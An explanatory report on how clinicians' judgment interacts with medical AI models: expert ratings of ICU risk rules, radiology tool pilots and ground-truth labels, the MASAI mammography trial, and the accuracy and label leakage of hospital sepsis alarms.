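where the sum runs over all the rules, D is a rule's difference in rank and S is the standard deviation of its ratings. A rule with a difference of 30 places and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a penalty factor of 60. If the clinicians were more divided, with a standard deviation of 1, the factor would be 30. The number λ sets how far to trust the clinicians. At zero the model ignores them, and at very high values it keeps only the rules on which the two rankings match exactly.

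Clinicians could instead write the rules themselves, as in the old expert systems, but an experiment with cancer patients suggests they are better at judging rules than at inventing them. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2024) used symptom diaries from 214 patients, who made 54 unplanned visits to a doctor or hospital. An expert wrote seven warning patterns, such as fever with fatigue, joint pain and cough. With thresholds the researchers added, the patterns caught none of the visits. Rules learned by computer caught only 19 per cent of what they were meant to catch, with 95 per cent false alarms. But two oncologists understood these rules and could suggest improvements, such as tightening a condition or ordering a blood test before calling the patient in.

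### The intubated patients who looked comatose

One of the most disputed rules in the intensive care data described patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well a person responds to speech and other stimuli. A very low score normally means the patient is gravely ill, and the clinicians ranked this group 43 places higher by risk than it ranked by mortality.

The explanation was intubation, the placing of a breathing tube in the windpipe. Staff could not assess the responsiveness of intubated patients, so the dataset gave them the lowest possible score. Because it had no variable for intubation, these patients could not be distinguished from those in a deep coma. Gennatas and colleagues recovered the missing information from MIMIC-III, a later release of the data. Of the 6,493 intubated patients, 19 per cent died, compared with 28 per cent of the 1,236 patients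 who had no tube and scored below 8. Intubated patients made up 84 per cent of the two groups combined, which brought the overall mortality to about 20 per cent. The model had therefore learned mostly from intubated patients, whereas the clinicians had been judging the risk of real coma.

The team that maintains the MIMIC dataset confirmed the coding. Researchers had cited MIMIC more than ten thousand times by the end of 2018, but according to Gennatas and colleagues, the problem had been largely ignored in the literature.

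Intubation also explained a fault in the data on the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a good sign, and the clinicians rated patients with high ratios as fairly safe, but more of these patients died than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54 per cent of patients, who had all been assigned the mean value of 332.60. Of the patients without a measurement, 6 per cent were intubated, compared with 60 per cent of those with one.

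The disputed rules applied to patients with ratios above about 337 or 342, just above the value filled in for missing ratios. They therefore excluded everyone whose ratio was missing, and about 60 per cent of the patients they selected were intubated. Among patients with ratios above 337, mortality was 4.6 per cent for those without a tube and 13 per cent for those with one. The clinicians' rating fit the patients without tubes, but the intubated majority raised the group's mortality to about 10 per cent.

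Intubation was a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affected both the inputs and the outcome. Gennatas and colleagues found that the model could still detect it, because the other variables predicted with 97 per cent accuracy whether a patient had a tube. They credit part of the discovery to Caruana and a colleague, Sarah Tan, who had pointed out earlier that filling in missing oxygen ratios with the mean misleads models.

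### Where the clinicians were wrong

Gennatas and colleagues examined the twelve rules with the largest disagreements, six in each direction.

| Patients the rules described | Number of rules | Clinicians' estimate of risk | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low coma score, fast heart rate | 1 | too high | intubated patients recorded as comatose |
| Low coma score, slower heart rate | 3 | too high | none given |
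| Old, but otherwise fairly stable | 2 | too high | clinicians overrated the danger of age |
| High blood urea or bilirubin | 4 | too low | clinicians underrated these signs |
| High oxygen ratio | 2 | too low | missing ratios and hidden intubation |

The researchers blamed the clinicians for six of the twelve and the data for three. The other three also involved low coma scores, so the miscoding may have affected them as well. High urea and bilirubin, which can point to failing kidneys and liver, were already known to predict death, so the clinicians' errors on those are hard to excuse. It is less clear whether they were wrong about age. The data suggest that being over 80 does not by itself make death in intensive care more likely if the patient's other signs are good. But doctors may admit only the sturdier 80-year-olds to intensive care, in which case this pattern would have the same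 kind of cause as the asthma rule.

A large disagreement therefore shows where to look, but doesn't establish whether the clinicians or the model are right. To settle the question of intubation, the researchers had to reconstruct a variable from another release of the data and write to the dataset's maintainers. The refitting step involves no such investigation, so it penalises a sound rule about urea as readily as a false one about coma. A team that relied on the automatic correction alone would discard true information along with the errors.

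### How much the models improved

Dropping disputed rules made the model worse on patients held back from the original data. This is expected because the computer had chosen the rules to fit those data, including their faults. Given enough data, developers who set λ by testing on such patients will choose zero and conclude that the clinicians have nothing to add.

The clinicians' ratings helped only when the model was tested on data that differed from its training data. Gennatas and colleagues tested it on recoded records of the same patients and on new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. In both tests, dropping the most disputed rules raised the AUC, but keeping only the 53 least disputed rules lowered it again. Models limited to rules with little disagreement also needed less training data, with performance levelling off at about 400 patients instead of 800. However, all the patients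 came from one hospital, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the recoded data.

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) tried the method in children's intensive care. The model predicted whether staff would successfully remove a child's breathing tube 12 hours later. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules in a median of 20 minutes. When the researchers dropped the three most disputed rules, the AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814 on later patients from the same unit, which could be due to chance. In a second unit, the AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.799.

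This gain is very small, about seven more correctly ordered pairs of cases in every 1,000, and Digitale and colleagues call it unlikely to be clinically meaningful. They also tried seven versions of the correction and had no separate dataset for choosing among them, so 0.799 is the best of seven results and probably slightly too high. Caruana and colleagues found that replacing exact measurements in the pneumonia model with ranges drawn up by medical experts lowered the AUC by about 0.01, so expert input can reduce accuracy by as much as it increased it here.

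The review of the children's data found no major fault. The most disputed rule covered children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were lightly sedated. In the training data, none of them came off the ventilator successfully in the next 12 hours, yet the clinicians thought their chances better than average. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the 12 hours as the point when someone judged the child ready to come off. But the success rate for such children was 20 per cent in the later patients and 40 per cent in the second unit. The zero success rate may therefore have been a quirk of the training data, and the clinicians' estimate may have been closer to the truth even if they misread the 12 hours.

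In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave experts more power over the model. They trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on second-by-second vital signs from 1,702 intensive care patients in Guangzhou, then used LASSO to cut its 3,198 rules to 389. Three experts scored each rule for plausibility. The team dropped rules that the experts found implausible and that were also in the least accurate third. It also dropped rules in which the same vital sign rose and fell at once. A panel of 15 experts then rewrote the conditions of the remaining 180 rules by majority vote.

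The F1 score, which combines the share of emergencies caught with the share of alerts that are correct, rose from 0.52 to 0.56 in Guangzhou. On American patients, it was 0.53 for the experts' rules and 0.48 for the random forest at its best setting. The team also re-tuned the numerical thresholds after the experts' changes, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the experts.

Despite its higher score, the expert-revised system caught fewer emergencies among the American patients than the random forest did, and gave less warning. It caught 1,045 of 2,529, with a median warning of 20 minutes. The random forest at its best setting caught 1,109, with a median warning of 40 minutes, but more of its alerts were false. Wang and colleagues think the experts' rules may be conservative. Some of the researchers work for Mindray, which makes the bedside monitors used in Guangzhou.

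Finding the coma-score fault mattered more than any of these gains in accuracy because it corrects how people interpret a dataset used in thousands of papers, a benefit that AUC does not measure.

### Models that do not yield readable rules

Having clinicians rate rules works when they recognise the model's inputs, such as age or heart rate. With such inputs, readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones. On the intensive care data, the 126 rules had a balanced accuracy of 74.4 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for a random forest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for patients who died and for those who survived. Readable models can still be too large to check, however. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check carefully. Wang and colleagues' rules have nearly nine conditions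 each, so the bedside display condenses them into nine simple patterns, such as a rising heart rate with falling blood pressure.

An image has no such named inputs. Gennatas and colleagues describe a neural network that seemed to outperform radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, but it relied partly on marks that revealed which hospital had taken the image, or whether staff had used a portable machine, as they do for sicker patients. Clinicians could not have found this by reading the network's millions of internal numbers.

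One way around the problem is to train a readable model on the same data as the network and use the readable model to inspect the data. The pneumonia project did this by accident, when the rules revealed what the network had very likely learned as well. But the rules contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes that the network had learned misleading patterns about both, and nobody suspected it until a newer model showed them twenty years later. In an interview with NCMJ, a North Carolina medical journal, he estimated that every model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong" for its intended use.

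Developers can also compare a model's rankings with clinicians' without extracting rules from the model. They could describe groups of patients in ordinary words, such as "X-rayed in bed with a portable machine", and compare the network's average prediction for each group with clinicians' ratings. If the inputs have names, they could also switch one from no to yes for the same patient and see whether the predicted risk falls. Neither check requires anyone to inspect how the model works, but somebody has to think of the group or variable first. The 1990s team could have tested its network for chest pain this way if anyone had thought to check that variable.

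## What happens when the ground truth is itself expert opinion?

In the intensive care data, each patient had either died in hospital or survived, so researchers could compare the clinicians' ratings with the outcome. In radiology there is often no such outcome to compare with. The label on a scan may only be one radiologist's opinion, in which case a model's AUC measures how well the model agrees with radiologists.

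From January to November 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues observed the radiology department of an American hospital, which they call Urbanside, while 23 managers considered which AI tools to adopt. The managers were physicians, and most still read scans daily or weekly. The researchers sat in on 31 evaluation meetings, conducted 22 interviews and reviewed more than 150 articles on diagnostic AI.

### Five tools and their labels

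The managers fully evaluated five tools during those months. They started with each tool's reported accuracy, usually an AUC, which radiologists have used for decades to compare imaging equipment. They then checked who had labelled the data, and trusted experienced specialists more than novices. Once the reported figures satisfied them, they tested the tools on their own hospital's images, using labels from their own radiologists.

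| Tool and task | Score the developers reported | Developers' labels | Labels in the Urbanside pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outline three regions of a tumour on MRI | 0.79, 0.84 and 0.91 for the three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist's outlines |
| Bone age: estimate the age of a child's skeleton from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three children's radiologists | Average of two children's radiologists |
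| Mammogram: mark abnormal regions as malignant or benign | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one breast radiologist's reading |
| Breast ultrasound: place a lesion in one of four grades of suspicion | 0.88, about 0.05 above radiologists | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist's reading, with biopsy or three-month follow-up for some patients |
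| Chest triage: sort X-rays into 14 disease categories and move urgent ones up the queue | 0.85 for one category and 0.90 to 0.97 for the others | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |

The brain tumour task is to draw a border, so the figures measure how much the tool's outline overlaps with the expert's, and are not AUCs. The usual measure is the Dice score. Two outlines that each enclose 100 pixels and share 80 of them score 0.8.

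For both breast tools, the developers' labels were better than the hospital's. Urbanside was checking a tool validated on biopsies against labels that, for most patients, were one radiologist's opinion.

### What the radiologists found

All five pilots disappointed the managers. The brain tumour tool's outlines included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour, and one manager called them "atrocious". To find out why, the managers began comparing the tools' way of reaching an answer with their own.

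For the mammogram tool, they learned that the radiologists in the developers' comparison had not looked at patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted the humans and the tool to do exactly the same task. In ordinary practice, radiologists look for changes since the last mammogram, and the profession regards skipping this step as malpractice. The ultrasound tool used even less information about the patient, because its only input was two regions that a physician had cropped from the image.

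The bone age tool raised a different problem. Radiologists estimate bone age by matching an X-ray of a child's hand to the closest image in an atlas, but they use several atlases and methods, sometimes within one hospital. One manager wondered whether the tool had simply learned a different standard from Urbanside's. Neuroradiologists also have several accepted ways to draw the border of a tumour, and these give different outlines.

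The managers then began to doubt their own labels. At one meeting they projected a colleague's tumour outline and found the centre patchy. The outline met the department's protocol, but one manager suggested that the protocol might not be good. Another manager said of the bone age readings, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." Radiologists disagree with each other, and the same radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research estimating that diagnostic errors occur in 10 to 20 per cent of cases.

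Errors of that size can make a pilot very hard to interpret. Suppose a radiologist labels 100 lesions as malignant or benign and gets 80 right. A tool gets 90 right, and its errors are unrelated to the radiologist's. The two agree on the 72 lesions that both get right and the 2 that both get wrong, so the tool appears to be 74 per cent accurate when scored against the radiologist's labels. A perfect tool would score 80 per cent, and a tool that gave the same answers as the radiologist, mistakes included, would score 100.

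### Why three tools went forward

The hospital kept exploring the brain tumour, bone age and chest tools, but the two breast tools stalled. This is surprising at first, because only the breast tools' developers had used biopsies.

Uncertainty about the right answer counted in favour of a tool when the existing method was poor. One manager called the department's way of measuring brain tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would improve on it. Nobody could show that either the tool's outlines or the radiologists' were right, but the tool might at least save time. The managers took a similar view of bone age.

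The chest tool had a less demanding job. It only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, and they still read every one. If it marked a healthy patient as urgent, someone else waited a few minutes longer. The managers could also adapt it to their needs. They changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients moved up the queue. The department chair had already approved the tool, which may have helped as much as any of these arguments.

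Breast radiologists, by contrast, can check a diagnosis rigorously against biopsy results or long-term follow-up. The pilots mostly didn't do this because it is slow and expensive. When the mammogram tool and a radiologist disagreed, each was sometimes wrong, and the managers could not work out whether the tool would help. The ultrasound tool seemed likely to slow radiologists down, since they had to draw boxes around each lesion in two views.

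In a later account, Lebovitz and colleagues add that managers decided to build a new breast cancer tool with the hospital's data scientists, using better labels.

### Three faults with different remedies

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the poor results to labels that record experts' know-what but not their know-how. This explanation groups together three faults, and correcting one does not correct the others.

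A wrong label misstates the patient's condition, as when a radiologist calls a cancer benign. A biopsy or a later diagnosis can reveal the error, and the remedy is better labels.

A missing input is side information that the tool does not receive, such as last year's mammogram. Perfect labels would not give the ultrasound tool a patient's family history. One way to detect this fault is to restrict radiologists to the tool's inputs and check whether their accuracy drops.

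Labels made under different standards can conflict even though each is correct by its own standard. If one atlas gives a girl's hand a bone age of ten and another gives it eleven, a tool trained on the first will seem wrong by a year in a hospital that uses the second. The remedy is to choose a standard and name it. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, give an example from Mars, where researchers trained a model to recognise 14 types of terrain and got 74 per cent accuracy. When they sorted the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new model, it reached 92 per cent. Which model is better depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need all 14 types.

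The mammogram tool shows why it helps to separate the faults. A table in the 2021 study lists biopsies as the developers' ground truth, while the 2023 account describes labels from a panel of radiologists who each saw a single mammogram. If the table is right, the labels were sound and the panel was the human comparison. The fault would then lie in the claim that the tool beat radiologists by 0.11, because those radiologists worked without the earlier images. If the 2023 account is right, the labels were weak as well, and even the 0.93 is doubtful.

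Biopsies also count against the idea that good labels must contain know-how. The managers considered a biopsy result a better standard than any radiologist's reading, even though it contains no information about how a radiologist thinks. Know-how matters most to a label when no biopsy or follow-up exists, because a careful process is then the best available evidence that the answer is right. Radiologists already use their process as evidence when they defend themselves in court by showing that they followed accepted practice.

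The study doesn't show which fault did the most damage. Lebovitz and colleagues publish no AUCs from the pilots, so the verdict that tools did "poorly" is based on the managers' reactions, and the researchers' 2023 account says only that "several" did extremely poorly. In most of the pilots, one or two local radiologists set the standard, so some of the apparent failures may have been the radiologists' own errors. But disagreement about tumour borders can't explain an outline that includes the scalp. That error may have been an ordinary failure of external validation, since the managers noticed that the brain tool's developers had used pristine research images, while the hospital's own were messier. The study covers one department and tools from 2019, so it is poor evidence of how accurate such tools are now. It is much better evidence of how physicians reason about a score and how long they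 can take to ask where the labels came from.

### How developers settle on a ground truth

Developers know about many of these problems. Högberg interviewed 15 researchers who build medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands for *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025). One had recruited neurologists to paint the regions of the brain onto scans slice by slice, which could take a whole working day per brain. Another used diagnosis codes from medical records and knew that some were wrong. He said doctors use perhaps a hundred of the thousands of codes available.

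Several of them worried that expert labels limit how accurate a model can be. As long as a doctor's reading is the ground truth, one said, "the machine can't be better than what the doctor was". But if doctors' mistakes are random, a model that learns from thousands of their readings can average many of the mistakes out and become more accurate than the doctors. A test that uses a doctor's readings as the correct answers still can't show that the model is better than the doctor. In the invented example above, the better of the two readers scored 74 per cent.

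Developers can look for better experts. One of Högberg's interviewees, who works on breast cancer risk, had seen studies in which one hospital was up to four times as accurate as another, so his team prefers data from elite university hospitals. But a model trained there may be used at hospitals with different patients and equipment. The team also trusts a woman's outcome five years after screening more than the radiologist's reading on the day, because the model is supposed to find cancers that the radiologist could not yet see.

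### Judging a screening programme by later cancers

Breast screening is one of the few areas of radiology where researchers can count such outcomes on a large scale. Some women are diagnosed with breast cancer after a normal screening result but before their next screening. These interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. A programme that misses fewer cancers should have fewer interval cancers.

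The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers as its main measure. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

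| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, reports them alongside a 44 per cent fall in radiologists' reading workload.

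The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI support therefore met the criterion, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers, because the difference, about 82 women against 93, could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", a stronger claim than the main outcome supports.

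The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger, but it needs careful reading. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found:

sensitivity = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI support this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 per cent. About two-thirds of the rise came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer cancers appearing later. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or would never have harmed the woman. The expert panel favours the first, more hopeful explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening can test this, because if AI support found real cancers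 early, radiologists should find fewer in that group next time.

Even with this uncertainty, MASAI avoids the problem that stopped the breast pilots at Urbanside, where somebody had to decide who was right whenever the mammogram tool and a radiologist disagreed. The Swedish researchers compared two groups of women and counted later diagnoses, regardless of how anyone had read the original images, so they didn't have to settle individual disagreements.

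The trial tested a way of dividing work between radiologists and the AI system, though. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show how the system would do alone, and the results include any tendency of radiologists to accept the system's wrong marks. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience.

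A larger trial may resolve some of this. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a £10 million programme that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Recruitment has begun, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### What outcomes cost and what they leave to opinion

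Outcome data is slow to collect. The MASAI team enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published the final results in January 2026, after following more than 100,000 women to observe roughly 175 interval cancers. By then, version 1.7 of the commercial AI system it used had a successor.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 44.5 per cent with the new version and 45.0 per cent with the old. A developer who tested only on the cancers found at screening would have reported clear progress and missed that it did not extend to interval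 cancers. A biopsy confirms a cancer, but a radiologist's suspicion usually determines who gets the biopsy, so even these labels depend partly on expert opinion.

Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of error, because some could not have been seen at screening. Radiologists have to review the old images to separate missed cancers from new ones. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists did this for 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. They judged that 37 had potentially been missed and found no visible signs in the other 82. If Swedish interval cancers divide the same way, flawless human reading would have lowered the control group's rate only to about 1.2 per 1,000, from 1.76.

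That division is again an expert's opinion, and often an uncertain one. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers together and sorted them into four classes. They called 17 per cent missed and 41 per cent truly absent from the earlier image. The remaining 42 per cent had shown faint signs, which a radiologist might reasonably have acted on or let pass. Faint signs are also easier to see in hindsight. An AI system might detect patterns that no radiologist can, so an image with "no visible signs" may still contain evidence of cancer.

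A hospital can therefore use outcomes to choose between two ways of working and still need radiologists to explain the failures. For bone age, it may have no convenient outcome to use. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same task and reporting how a model does on each. Urbanside could have scored its bone age tool against each atlas and each radiologist separately, and then the radiologists against one another. If two radiologists agreed with each other no more often than with the tool, the tool's readings would be no more unusual than a radiologist's, though all three could still share the same mistake.

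Even when no outcome can verify the labels, an outcome can sometimes show whether the tool serves its purpose. A hospital can test whether the chest triage tool is worth having without knowing the correct answer in 14 disease categories. It could let the tool order the queue on randomly chosen days, then compare how long patients who turned out to need emergency treatment waited for a radiologist to read their X-ray on days with and without the tool.

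## What changed when clinicians were left out?

Urbanside's radiologists could reject a tool they distrusted, and even when they kept one, they read every X-ray themselves. Other clinicians have had less say. Some could ignore a system's alerts but had no part in choosing its label or inputs. For others, a formula's output determined the decision, and nobody who knew the patient could change it.

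Sepsis alarms are a good case for studying what happens when clinicians are left out of building a tool, because American hospitals use several and researchers have published details of how they work. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops.

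### Epic's first sepsis alarm

Epic Systems sells electronic records software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model regularly gives each patient a score between 0 and 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a University of Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays in the university's own hospital. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 per cent. It flagged 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, but only about one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis.

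The alarm also added little to what doctors were already doing, since most of the septic patients it caught received antibiotics promptly. Only 183 did not, so staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alarm might have sped up.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the way Epic's developers had labelled sepsis. They had counted every case billed as sepsis, although hospitals bill differently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The label worked badly for the patients who most need an alarm, those whose sepsis nobody has recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

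### Alerts that came after the doctor's suspicion

Including antibiotic orders in the model's inputs made the problem worse. An antibiotic order is a process variable, like the timing of blood tests in the Boston records, and it reveals what the doctor suspects.

Suppose a patient arrives with a fever. At 2 p.m. a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order raises the model's score, which triggers an alert at 2:15. At 5 p.m. the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. Measured against those criteria, the alert came almost three hours early, but the doctor already suspected sepsis when it appeared.

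Researchers call this label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured it across 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. The study treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. (A blood culture looks for bacteria, and high lactate can mean that organs are short of oxygen.) In 85 per cent of the septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times, counting fewer of its predictions each time.

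| Predictions counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than picking patients at random, because about 5 per cent of all the patients had sepsis.

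The method may exaggerate the fall because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, so patients without sepsis had many more chances to receive a high score. Records also contain less information early in a stay, which the researchers tried to account for in further analyses. But even if the true figure is somewhat above 0.47, much of the model's apparent performance came from information clinicians already had.

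Epic disputed the 2021 findings, replying that the study had ignored the fine-tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model (MedCity News, 2021). It also cited researchers at the University of Colorado's health system, who found the model more accurate than their existing early warning score. Both points could be true even if the model performed poorly at Michigan, where staff used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A different threshold would not have changed the AUC. The Michigan studies measured predictions, not harm, so they do not show that any patient did worse because of the model's alerts.

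### What Epic changed

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began developing a new model in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared. The published criticism therefore can't have started the work, though it may have influenced it. The new version, released in 2022, used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, as the label. It also replaced the original regression formula with boosted trees and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients.

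*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the sepsis model on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the sepsis criteria, across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

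The second version also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Epic appears to have corrected much of the original fault. Because both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, this comparison is better controlled than any between rival systems. But Epic changed the label, the algorithm and the local training together, so the study can't show which change mattered most.

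False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours. The second version also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded 10 to 30 per cent of septic patients, depending on the health system.

The new label still depends on clinicians. Under Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, a patient counts as infected only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the patient would be labeled not septic, and an alert would count as a false alarm. The study therefore can't show how well the model finds the cases that clinicians overlook. It also wasn't designed to show whether the model saves lives.

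The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians its predictions. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under a public health definition. The patients and the model's scores were the same in each case, but the number of visits counted as septic ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition.

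Most visits in that study ended with the emergency department sending the patient home, and a model can easily rank those patients below patients with sepsis. The AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, and it was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions from before the first lactate order. Wong, Currey and colleagues found almost no fall in the equivalent test, so it is unclear how much the second version still follows clinicians' suspicions.

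### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Clinicians at Duke University Hospital had a much larger part in building their alarm. They proposed the project in 2015, after an earlier alert system had worn staff out without improving patients' outcomes (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). The hospital launched the alarm, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018.

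The clinicians influenced how sepsis was labelled, who received the alerts and how staff responded. They started from Medicare's definition of sepsis and decided the threshold and time window for each measurement. Emergency staff were tired of alerts, so the clinicians decided not to send them these. Instead, a nurse from the rapid response team, which goes to patients across the hospital who are getting worse, watches the scores on a tablet and calls the emergency doctor about anyone at high risk. The doctor has to confirm sepsis before the nurse moves the patient to the treatment list.

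Before the launch, the team ran the system silently for three months. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alert threshold, and the team set a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour, the most it thought one nurse could handle. Staff kept correcting the system after launch. At first, the nurse handling the alerts called a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team later had the nurse call the patient's bedside nurse directly.

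Clinicians were involved in developing Sepsis Watch, but the model still uses their own orders, including antibiotics and lactate tests, as inputs. The developers kept these inputs because they improved performance, although similar information had made Epic's first version look more accurate than it was. The inputs may be less of a problem at Duke because the alarm is also used to check that patients get the remaining tests and treatment. Before the launch, 90 per cent of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department had a blood culture within three hours, but only 62 per cent had antibiotics in that time, and only 51 per cent had both of these and a lactate test. A nurse's check could therefore still help patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

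The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainees who helped. Sendak and colleagues report no results for patients. They planned to compare treatment and deaths before and after the launch, but that design can't separate the effect of the model from that of a nurse calling doctors about sepsis. They also warn of a feedback loop. If alerts prompt doctors to treat patients who would never have developed sepsis, those treatments enter the data used to train later versions of the model.

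### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which sends sepsis alerts to the doctors and nurses treating the patient. A doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who used TREWS at a community hospital.

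The clinicians preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous alert, which had kept flagging patients after the diagnosis was clear. Most could not explain how TREWS worked, and some wrongly thought that it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, but they used it anyway. They came to trust it by observing it with their own patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and questioning the developers. Some worried that other clinicians would stop assessing patients for themselves.

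Feedback from clinicians also changed the timing of the alarm. Doctors wanted to check an alert by examining the patient, which they cannot do before there are visible signs of illness. The developers therefore made TREWS wait for a sign that an organ was failing. Waiting gives up some of the early warning that an alarm is usually meant to provide, and some patients may lose time, but an earlier alert would not help them if doctors dismissed it.

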